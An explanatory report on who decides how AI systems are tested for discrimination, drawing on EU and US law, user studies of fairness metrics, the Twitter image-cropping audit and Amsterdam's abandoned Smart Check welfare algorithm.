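| EU AI Act, rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | No right to be heard; an explanatory recital says deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups |
| EU AI Act, workplace systems | Employers | Information for workers and their representatives before use |
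| EU data protection law, impact assessment | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | A request for their views or their representatives' views, "where appropriate" |

Only the last row requires companies to ask affected people what they think, and the company decides when asking is appropriate and does not have to follow the answer. National labour law can go further. In Germany, an employer needs approval from the works council, which employees elect, for its guidelines on selecting staff, even if it used AI to draw them up. However, the council represents existing employees, not applicants.

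Many of the details that legislators left out of the AI Act will come from technical standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies, to draft the standards. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so most developers will probably follow one if they can. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

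The Act calls for balanced representation in this work, and consumer groups and trade unions can take part. But drafting takes years of technical meetings, and a small disability charity usually can't pay an engineer to attend them as a large company can. If the experts write a particular metric or threshold into a standard, they will make a choice that legislators avoided, and it will apply to thousands of systems. Their choice would not bind a judge in a discrimination case. Wachter and colleagues warn that fixing such thresholds in code would shift power from judges to developers.

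Affected people can also turn to equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law. The European Union gives these bodies access to documents about AI systems through the national authorities that supervise the market. An equality body could use the documents to investigate a pattern that no single applicant could see, but only if somebody has measured it.

### What company lawyers add, and what they block

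A lawyer can stop an engineering team from adopting a fix that a court would reject, such as separate pass marks for women and men. Lawyers can also obtain information that engineers can't. Under Colorado's new act, developers and deployers are each liable for their own share of the fault when a system discriminates, and contracts that shift this liability to the other party are generally void. An employer's lawyer therefore has a strong reason to demand test results from the software firm before signing a contract.

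The same lawyer may prefer that nobody write such results down. Suppose the data scientist reports an impact ratio of 0.6 in May and the firm releases the hiring screen in June anyway. In a later lawsuit, that report would be evidence that the firm knew about the disparity. This is one reason some employers run their tests under legal privilege.

Privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a claimant who gets the applicants' records in a lawsuit can have an expert calculate the same ratio. Showing the analysis to outsiders can forfeit the protection, which gives the lawyer a reason to keep it from an advocacy group or a panel of applicants, even if their comments would be useful.

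Legislators can make organisations less afraid to test for bias. US credit law, for example, protects the results of some voluntary "self-tests" if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check a model.

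Disclosure rules can discourage testing for bias. Colorado's act requires developers to tell deployers about the "known limitations" of their systems but doesn't require them to test for bias. A developer that has never compared its system's results for women and men has no known gap to disclose. It still risks a discrimination claim, but a cautious lawyer might think that safer than having a bad result on file.

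Lawyers also control access to data about groups. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so those that want to measure a racial gap often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Wachter and colleagues explain that Europe's reluctance to collect such data owes much to its catastrophic misuse in the Second World War. This reluctance can leave claimants without evidence. In two cases, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation did not have to hand over other people's personal data to someone who alleged discrimination. The Omnibus now lets a European company collect much of the data it needs to check its own system, but doesn't give rejected applicants a right to see the result.

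## How can affected people help to choose and run the measurements?

None of the laws described above requires a company to ask job applicants which gaps to look for. Researchers have tried several ways of asking people without technical training, and users have tested some products on their own initiative.

### Handing over the engineers' decisions

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 30 people who had never worked on AI to choose the groups, the metric and the acceptable gap. Each person spent nearly two hours with a researcher and an interactive tool, which showed how a model had used 20 details about each of 200 loan applicants to rate them as good or bad credit risks. The model rated about 76% of them correctly.

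The participants first picked the details on which the model should not discriminate, and ranked them. For each detail, they chose one of eight fairness metrics or described their own. The tool explained the eight metrics in plain language, with charts and worked calculations. The participants then set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Finally, the researcher told them that metrics can conflict and invited them to change their ranking, and ten did.

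Luo and colleagues analysed the choices of 26 participants, who picked six details each on average. Participants chose gender and foreign-worker status 21 times each and age 20 times, the three details that experts usually check in this dataset. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, 12 chose the number of dependants and ten chose the purpose of the loan. Together they chose every detail except the size of the loan.

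No discrimination law protects people without a telephone number, but many participants objected to the use of such details because they seemed irrelevant to whether someone would repay. A bank can check its records to see whether these details are relevant. Others thought that a bank had no business judging what people borrow money for, and repayment records can't show whether that objection is right.

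The participants produced 128 pairs of a detail and a metric:

| Metric | What it asks | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the result stay the same if only this detail changed? | 31 |
| Custom | Whatever the participant specified, usually a combination of metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Do good borrowers in each group pass at the same rate? | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Do groups pass at the same rate among people who are alike in relevant ways? | 18 |
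| Consistency | Do similar applicants get the same result? | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Do good borrowers pass at the same rate in each group, and bad ones too? | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Do groups pass at the same rate overall? | 0 |

Two other metrics accounted for the remaining three pairs. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it compares selection rates, as the four-fifths rule and New York's audits do. Most participants used different metrics for different details, whereas engineers often apply one metric to everything.

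The counterfactual test, the participants' most popular choice, has a serious weakness. In the form used here, it changes one detail and leaves the others alone, so a model that never uses that detail always passes. The health risk score did not use race, so it would have passed a test that changed only race. The test reflects a reasonable principle, that an irrelevant detail should not change a person's result, but a company that relied on it alone could miss a proxy for that detail.

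### Are ordinary people stricter than experts?

Participants who chose the counterfactual test for age accepted a departure of 6% on average. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers accepted 3.2%. Luo and colleagues compare these figures with the 20% shortfall allowed under the four-fifths rule and the 10% that developers commonly allow, and conclude that the participants expected more fairness than experts do.

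The comparison is rough because the percentages measure different things. In the hiring screen, where men pass at 50%, a limit of six percentage points is stricter than the four-fifths rule, because it requires women to pass at 44% or more while the rule allows 40%. But if a system selected 10% of men, the same limit would allow it to select 4% of women, an impact ratio of 0.4, which is below the 0.8 the rule requires. In a group of 30 applicants, changing one decision moves the selection rate by 3.3 points, which is more than the average limit for foreign workers.

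The participants could also set strict limits without having to give up any accuracy or turn away any good borrowers. Some relaxed an initial demand for perfection when they thought about what was feasible, so they might have relaxed it further if they had seen the trade-offs.

A second study gives less support to the idea that the public is stricter. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people on the same kind of credit model. Most of the limits the participants set ranged from 0% to 20%. Two participants rejected a single limit and set different ones for different situations.

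### Criteria of their own

In that second study, the researchers asked participants what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. The participants then turned their answers into criteria that a computer could check. They could use a standard metric, combine several, build a new formula from menus, or write rules about how the model should use each detail. When participants could not express an idea with the tool, a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

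The 18 participants produced 47 criteria, of which only 15 were existing metrics used unchanged. Another eight combined existing metrics and required the model to pass all of them. For example, one participant wanted a credit rating to stay the same if only the applicant's gender changed, and also wanted men and women to receive good ratings at the same rate. The second requirement, demographic parity, would catch a proxy for gender that the first, a counterfactual test, misses. Nobody had chosen demographic parity in the earlier study, so people's dislike of it may depend on how researchers present the options.

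Six criteria were new measures of the model's results. Three participants independently came up with the false negative rate, here the share of good borrowers whom the model rates as bad, although the researchers had not shown it to them. They applied it to everyone rather than comparing groups. Another participant redefined the groups to protect people under 25 and over 65, whereas researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young.

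The largest category, with 18 criteria from 12 people, concerned the model's inputs. Ten of these criteria barred certain details, such as gender or a telephone number. Others allowed gender as an input but gave it no weight, or required credit history to carry the most weight. In the study with 26 participants, the researchers had excluded four more people from the analysis because they thought about fairness in terms of inputs, but the later result suggests that these people were not unusual.

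Rules about a model's inputs can backfire, since removing sex sometimes widens the gap between women and men. It is coherent for an applicant to object to a bank using her sex even when it would help her, but she should know the likely effect before she asks for a rule against it. Such a rule is easiest to check in a simple model like the one in the study, where each input has a visible weight.

The participants in both studies were potential borrowers, recruited partly through a university, and none had been refused by this model. The researchers gave them no personal results, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it favours them. Most participants in the second study tried to imagine how others might suffer, while five drew on their own disadvantages. One of the five said a lender had rejected them because they were an immigrant. A panel of refused applicants might produce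 more criteria based on personal experience of disadvantage.

### Turning many answers into one policy

A bank can't give each applicant a separate fairness policy, so Luo and colleagues suggest several ways to combine individual choices. Engineers could adopt the most popular pairs of details and metrics, with the most common limit for each. Participants could negotiate until they agree, or engineers could search for a model that comes as close as possible to satisfying everyone.

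Suppose five applicants are asked for the largest gap in selection rates they would accept from the hiring screen, and they answer 0, 2, 5, 5 and 20 percentage points. The most common answer is 5, the average is 6.4, and only a gap of 0 would satisfy everyone. A screen with a gap of 6 points passes if the company uses the average and fails if it uses the most common answer. Whoever picks the formula can therefore decide the result without changing anyone's answer.

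Choosing by popularity also lets a majority leave out a concern that matters only to a few people. If one applicant in 30 is disabled, applicants voting on which groups to check may never choose disability. Negotiation gives the disabled applicant a chance to persuade the others, but it takes time, may end in deadlock and is hard to run with thousands of people. Satisfying everyone is impossible when metrics conflict mathematically, so somebody still has to decide which demands take priority.

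Some participants in the second study proposed rules for their own lists of criteria. Eight required a set number of criteria to pass, including two who required all of them, and others required only their highest priorities to pass. A company could ask a whole panel to choose such a rule before anyone sees the results. Neither study built a model from the combined choices, so it is unknown whether the participants would have considered the outcome fair.

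### Do participants understand what they are judging?

These exercises are of little use if people misunderstand the metrics they choose. The evidence from the credit studies is encouraging. In the study with 18 people, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz at the end. But the quiz was multiple choice, so participants could recognise or guess answers, and a researcher had guided each of them for about 90 minutes.

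In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard called FairAware with staff from a human resources (HR) company. They tested it with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, who worked online without a researcher present. The dashboard showed how a system matched 10,000 fictional candidates to vacancies. It reported four metrics and combined them into an overall fairness score, with weights that users could change.

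The participants had three tasks. First, they chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that the system treated worst. Second, they set the weights to match their own idea of fairness. Third, they looked for other attributes that might explain the bias they had found. Before and after the tasks, they answered nine questions about how the metrics and the overall score worked. Six of the questions required a written answer.

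On the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually "gender" instead of "female", and four named the wrong group. Yet the median score on the questions was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Participants who understood more were no better at finding the worst-treated group, but those who spent longer on the task were. The dashboard showed the groups with the worst scores, so participants could find the answer without knowing what the scores meant.

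How well participants thought they understood the tool correlated only weakly with how well they scored (0.26, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Their confidence correlated more strongly with their earlier familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). HR employees scored no better than job seekers, so these results are no reason for a company to trust its recruiters' reading of such a dashboard over its applicants' reading.

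The low scores are partly specific to FairAware. Questions involving its overall score carried 72% of the marks, and participants had used the dashboard for only about 17 minutes when they took the second test. Verheyden and colleagues doubt that a confusing screen is the main explanation, because people who found the work more demanding did not score significantly worse. But someone who doesn't follow how four metrics combine into one number can still have a clear view about whether age should affect which jobs people see.

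### Should those who understand more have more say?

Verheyden and colleagues recommend that organisations combining people's preferences into a policy give more weight to those who have shown that they understand the metrics. They worry that a confident participant with a mistaken idea could lead a group to the wrong conclusion. Someone who wants equal treatment but misreads a chart may vote for the less equal model, so counting that vote in full does not serve the voter.

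Weighting votes by test score changes the result, however. Suppose ten applicants would accept a gap of 2 points and ten would accept 10 points. With equal votes, the average is 6. If the second ten score twice as high and get twice the weight, the average rises to 7.3, and the company would tolerate a larger gap because the applicants who minded it less did better on the test.

One objection to weighting people's input by their test scores is that it returns power to experts, who write the questions, mark the answers and have the most practice with the material. In the FairAware study, people who were more familiar with graphs scored slightly higher. Weighting by score could therefore give more influence to applicants with more schooling, even if the company's system treated those with less schooling worse.

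The experts can also be wrong. Verheyden and colleagues describe the belief that a high impact ratio means a system is fair as a misunderstanding, and say that a high ratio indicates the opposite. But they earlier say that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, and by that definition people who hold the belief would be right. This looks like a writing error, but the same error in an answer key would take votes away from participants who had understood the metric.

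The case for weighting people's answers by their scores on a statistics test is strongest when they make predictions, such as whether a new threshold would help older candidates. It is weak when they say what they want, because a low score does not make someone's interest in getting a job less important. A better use of the tests, which Verheyden and colleagues also propose, is to find out what confuses people and explain it again before they choose. Engineers could also describe the options by their effects, such as ten more interviews for women. If a company requires a test, its product managers should take it too, because many practitioners have run fairness metrics without knowing what the metrics meant.

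### Imagining harm before there is anything to measure

All these exercises need a working model, and by the time one exists, the company has chosen the target variable and spent much of its budget. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) proposes asking affected people earlier, using short stories about what might go wrong.

In their method, a language model first suggests who might be affected by a planned system, and the researchers shorten the list. They then write five stories for each party, one for each kind of bias. A story might concern unrepresentative training data, a poor proxy, or a tool that replaces human judgement although it was designed only to assist it. Readers of each story choose up to two likely harms from a list, such as a lost opportunity or damage to health. The researchers arrange the answers in a grid by affected party and kind of bias. In each cell, they keep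 the harms that at least half of the readers chose, or the most common ones if none reached half. They then use a statistical test to check whether readers link any harm to one kind of bias more than to the others.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried this for medical diagnosis and hiring, using 40 stories. Predictably, readers mostly expected biased diagnosis to damage patients' health and biased hiring to deprive applicants of opportunities. A design team could learn something new from other answers. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy, 63% thought it would deny a group of patients the chance to define their own identity. When a company had checked its hiring system on unrepresentative data, 56% thought the system would reinforce stereotypes about a group of applicants. A team that measures only gaps in selection rates would miss both harms.

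The results are uncertain, partly because only about 16 people read each story. A result of 50% therefore has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. Of the eight combinations of a field and an affected party, only one gave strong evidence that the harms readers expected depended on the kind of bias. Four more passed a looser test, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence. Some readers also chose violence as a harm in stories that contained no violence.

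The method is also less participatory than its description suggests. The readers were 251 students, mostly in science and technology, and the researchers pooled their answers with the language model's. The students could choose only from a list the researchers supplied. Many of them will have been patients or job applicants, but they also answered for marginalised groups and hospital managers. Tantalaki and colleagues accept that future studies should recruit people who actually hold each role. Until someone compares such forecasts with what happens after launch, the grid is best used as a list of questions to ask while the design can still change.

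### What Twitter's users saw

People can also start the testing themselves. In a user-led audit, users of a system collect evidence that it treats some groups worse, usually without the owner's help. Someone notices an odd result, tries variations and posts them, and others repeat the test with their own examples.

The best-known case dates from September 2020, when users of Twitter, now called X, noticed that its cropped previews of long or wide photos seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a picture of a video call in which the preview showed a white man and left out his Black colleague. Another picture contained Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell. Users also complained that the software favoured men over women and sometimes cropped pictures of women to their chests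 or legs.

One user pointed out at the time that a few striking pictures can't show how often something happens, so another ran 92 trials with standard photographs of Black and white faces on a plain white background. In those trials, the software favoured the Black faces.

Twitter had trained the software on recordings of eye movements to predict which part of a picture people would look at first. It gave every point in a photo a score and placed the crop around the highest one. Even a tiny difference in score therefore decides which face people see. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, the preview shows only the first every time anyone posts the picture.

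### What the engineers measured

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested the complaints from inside the company in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photos of celebrities whose race and gender were on public record, and sorted the photos into groups of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, placed the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A system that treated the groups equally would pick each one half of the time.

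Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the differences from 50%. The last column below follows from them:

| Comparison | Favoured group | How often the crop chose it | Other group's rate divided by the favoured group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
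| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |

The users were right about race, although the average effect was smaller than the viral pictures suggested. They were wrong about which gender the crops favored. If the four-fifths rule applied to photo crops, the overall comparison by race would pass, but the comparison between Black and white women would fail.

The racial result depended on the set-up. When the engineers scored each photo separately before comparing them, the preference for white men turned into a preference for Black men, and the gap between Black and white women shrank. They suspect that the model responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain why the 92 trials on white backgrounds had the opposite result. They add that this explanation does not excuse the disparity.

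The complaint about women's bodies is the best example of what users can add. The engineers examined 100 photos of women and 100 of men, and the crop missed the head in only about three of each hundred. In those cases the software had usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter concluded that it had found no evidence of a bias towards women's bodies.

In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane began with the pictures users had complained about. Most were full-length photos from red-carpet events, with sponsors' logos in the background, so they gathered 336 photos of women at such events and ran them through Twitter's software. The software cropped 138 of them (41%) to focus on the woman's body. Google's cropping tool left out part of the face in only three, and Apple's model had no such failures.

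Both tests can be correct. The software often centred the crop on a logo or an accessory that happened to be level with a woman's body, so it may not have learned to favour bodies. Red-carpet photos are also a small and unusual part of what people post, so the 41% figure can't be applied to the whole site. But as Yee and colleagues recognise, the woman in the picture gets the same crop whatever the cause. The test on a general sample of celebrity photos barely detected the problem, and the outside researchers knew where to look for it from the users' examples.

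### What the company changed, and what it paid outsiders to find

Yee and colleagues argued that equalising the rates in the table would not be enough, because the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. Cropping a dark-skinned person out of a photo of software engineers has a different meaning from cropping that person out of a photo of criminals. They compared several replacements. Picking the crop at random in proportion to the scores would stop the same face from always being chosen, but the photo would then look different each time. Letting users choose the centre would give them full control but require some effort.

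Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the cropping software. In March 2021 it began testing a version that showed photos of standard proportions in full and gave users an accurate preview before posting. It released this version to everyone in May. Twitter concluded that cropping is "a decision best made by people". Users had raised the problem and gained control over their pictures, but the company chose the remedy. A social network can also stop cropping photos much more easily than a bank can stop deciding who gets a loan.

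Similarly, the audit was easy to start because anyone could post two faces and see the result at once. A woman rejected for a job sees a single decision and can't easily apply again as a man to see whether the decision changes. Applicants would have to pool their results or get access to the system before they could do what Twitter's users did in an afternoon.

In the summer of 2021 Twitter gave outsiders access to its cropping model and offered prizes for showing how it could do harm. It modelled this "bias bounty" on the bug bounties that companies pay to people who report security flaws. The researcher Bogdan Kulynych won by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the model tended to score them higher when they looked younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Twitter's engineers had compared people only by race and gender, so their test could not have revealed a preference for youth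 or slimness.

A bounty lets entrants decide which harms to look for, but it favours people who can run and modify code. Twitter held the contest after it had stopped using the model on most photos, so the company risked little by inviting criticism. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed the decision to open the algorithm to the public but said that companies also need internal "bias and harms teams". The contest covered only one version of one model, so Twitter would still have needed its own staff to test the next one.

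## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm?

Amsterdam consulted affected people before it launched its welfare algorithm, and they told the city to stop. Between 2019 and 2023 the city built and tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer checking. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project through interviews with people on every side.

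The reporters came from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave them several versions of the model, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust the city to some extent, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures.

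### Why the city wanted a model

A caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

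Missed errors can also hurt applicants, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

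Amsterdam officials knew that a welfare algorithm could do serious harm. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

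Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects the score. The model could not refuse anyone a benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

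The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could learn any bias the caseworkers had shown against an ethnic group. The records also gave a distorted picture of how common problems were. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only around 7% of people.

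### An equal burden of wrongful investigation

City officials decided that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. They measured this as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did contain errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with three other measures for the city's first model:

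| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of those it flagged as suspicious were flagged wrongly. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure focused too narrowly on efficient predictions and not enough on the effect on vulnerable groups.

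The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which counts only people who should not have been flagged. The two are related:

share of group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × share of group with nothing to investigate

The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had made the groups equal on its own measure by cutting the non-Dutch figure from 17.7% to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly might reasonably care more about that difference than about the burden on the whole group.

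A practical argument for the city's choice, though, is that an organisation can calculate that measure from the cases it investigates anyway. To calculate the false positive rate, the organisation would also need to know the truth about the applications nobody investigated.

### The experts approved and the recipients refused

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021.

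Over that meeting and two more, the council got the city to reduce the number of variables and drop some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 its members wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The two sides were counting different things, since the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent by the council's figure. If caseworkers flagged 7%, they would send 70 people to the investigators, more than 35 of whom would have done nothing wrong. These numbers could lead an official to want a more accurate tool and a recipient to want fewer people investigated, with or without a tool.

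Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed. "There was too much emotion in that group", he said, and its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't address their point about proportionality. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said they had wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. Nobody could yet tell them, because the city had not tested the system on recent applications.

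### Both the model and the caseworkers were biased

The city went ahead with the model and got its first results in May 2022. It had run the model on applications from the previous year, and experts had rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. These differences appeared even though the model did not use nationality or gender.

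The team also tested the city's human caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before launching a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality. The gap between those groups nearly disappeared, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

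The algorithm was fair by one measure and for the groups the team had tried to help. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, because the team had not tried to correct that. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between metrics.

Reweighting also hurt full-time parents. The first model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. Ionescu and colleagues advise comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting, but the city could not have noticed this change because it did not include parenthood in its bias analysis. The city had some reason to include it, because its old scorecard had counted parenthood as a sign of risk.

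### The live pilot

In spring 2023, the city published Smart Check in the public register. The entry described the model as better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, wrote to officials to object. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and that if the city fixed this, migrant women in certain postcodes might still be worse off. He also doubted that a government could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens would do.

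The project had been under way for years before city councillors learned of it in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The elected politicians therefore had less opportunity to shape the system than the advisory committee did.

The pilot ran for a few months in mid-2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly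 flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

The model flagged too many applications. It had learned from records in which problems were far more common than in ordinary applications, so the passing score of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the score, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Part of the gap between women and men could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 4% of the time. Staff judged which flags were wrong, so a change in how they judged applications could also have shifted the results.

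The pilot also could not show whether women would have done better under the old process, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening and the city no longer had their choices to compare with the model's. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the system wasn't discriminating. The 1,600 applications were probably too few to rule out discrimination across so many possible groups.

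He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What they learned from it

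Amsterdam's testing can be seen as a success. The city found the problem within 1,600 applications and stopped, whereas Rotterdam, which used a similar system, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups. This counts in favour of Amsterdam's approach. But the model had passed the tests before launch, and the city found the problem only by trying the model on people who needed the money.

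Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result. The risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the Participation Council had opposed the pilot. Its members had been right to distrust the city's assurances. The pilot could not have settled their separate argument about proportionality, whatever its result, because even a perfectly even-handed model might subject too many people to suspicion.

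Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, called whether these systems should exist a difficult question and suggested that preventing fraud in the first place might be better. For now, Bodaar rejects using AI to assess welfare applications. "Niente, zero, nada", he said, though he thought the city might have started too early with too complicated a system.

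Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable that dropping the model sent the city back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet didn't dispute that the caseworkers discriminated, saying "we have always said that".

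The most serious criticism of the city seems to be that it found bias in both processes but acted on only one. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare system, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. De Zwart would have spent the effort on something else, such as an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

The city did change some of its rules. In October 2023, shortly before the pilot ended, the mayor and her executive replied to a critical report from the local audit office on the city's algorithms in general. In the reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), they agreed to make decisions about fairness themselves, to require their own approval for high-risk algorithms, and to discuss with the city council how far bias could be ruled out. That would give politicians an earlier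 say than IJmker had. The mayor and her executive still considered a ban on algorithms unnecessary, and argued that a well-designed algorithm can be less biased than a caseworker.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly. The published decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), doesn't mention Smart Check. The city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients until a new arrangement was ready. The city's advice to staff on involving residents in AI projects, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, now uses Smart Check as an example. It calls the Participation Council's input "valuable" and notes that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but leaves out that the Participation Council had asked the city to do so.

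## When does the participation of affected people change a system?

Amsterdam's Participation Council got variables removed from the welfare algorithm but had no power to stop it. In 1969 the urban planner Sherry Arnstein described such differences in power as a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs. She was writing about city planning in the United States, but her ladder also fits AI systems:

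| Rung | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy | Attend an exercise meant to win them over or change their attitude | A meeting held to sell a finished system to its critics |
| Informing | Learn what others have decided | The notice that New York job applicants get about a hiring tool |
| Consultation | Give an opinion that others may ignore | The 64,500 comments on the 2026 US credit rule |
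| Placation | Sit on a body that advises while others decide | Amsterdam's Participation Council |
| Partnership | Share a decision, so that neither side can make it alone | A German works council's approval of staff selection guidelines |
| Delegated power | Make the main decisions, or veto those of officials | A panel of applicants that could block a hiring screen |
| Citizen control | Run the whole programme | A community that owns its data and its model |

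Arnstein called the middle rungs, from informing to placation, "tokenism", because officials can do all of it without giving up authority. Her ladder ranks participation by how much power people have, but people with little power sometimes have a large effect. Twitter's users had no formal say over its cropping software, yet the company stopped using it on most photos.

### Eighty projects, mostly consultation

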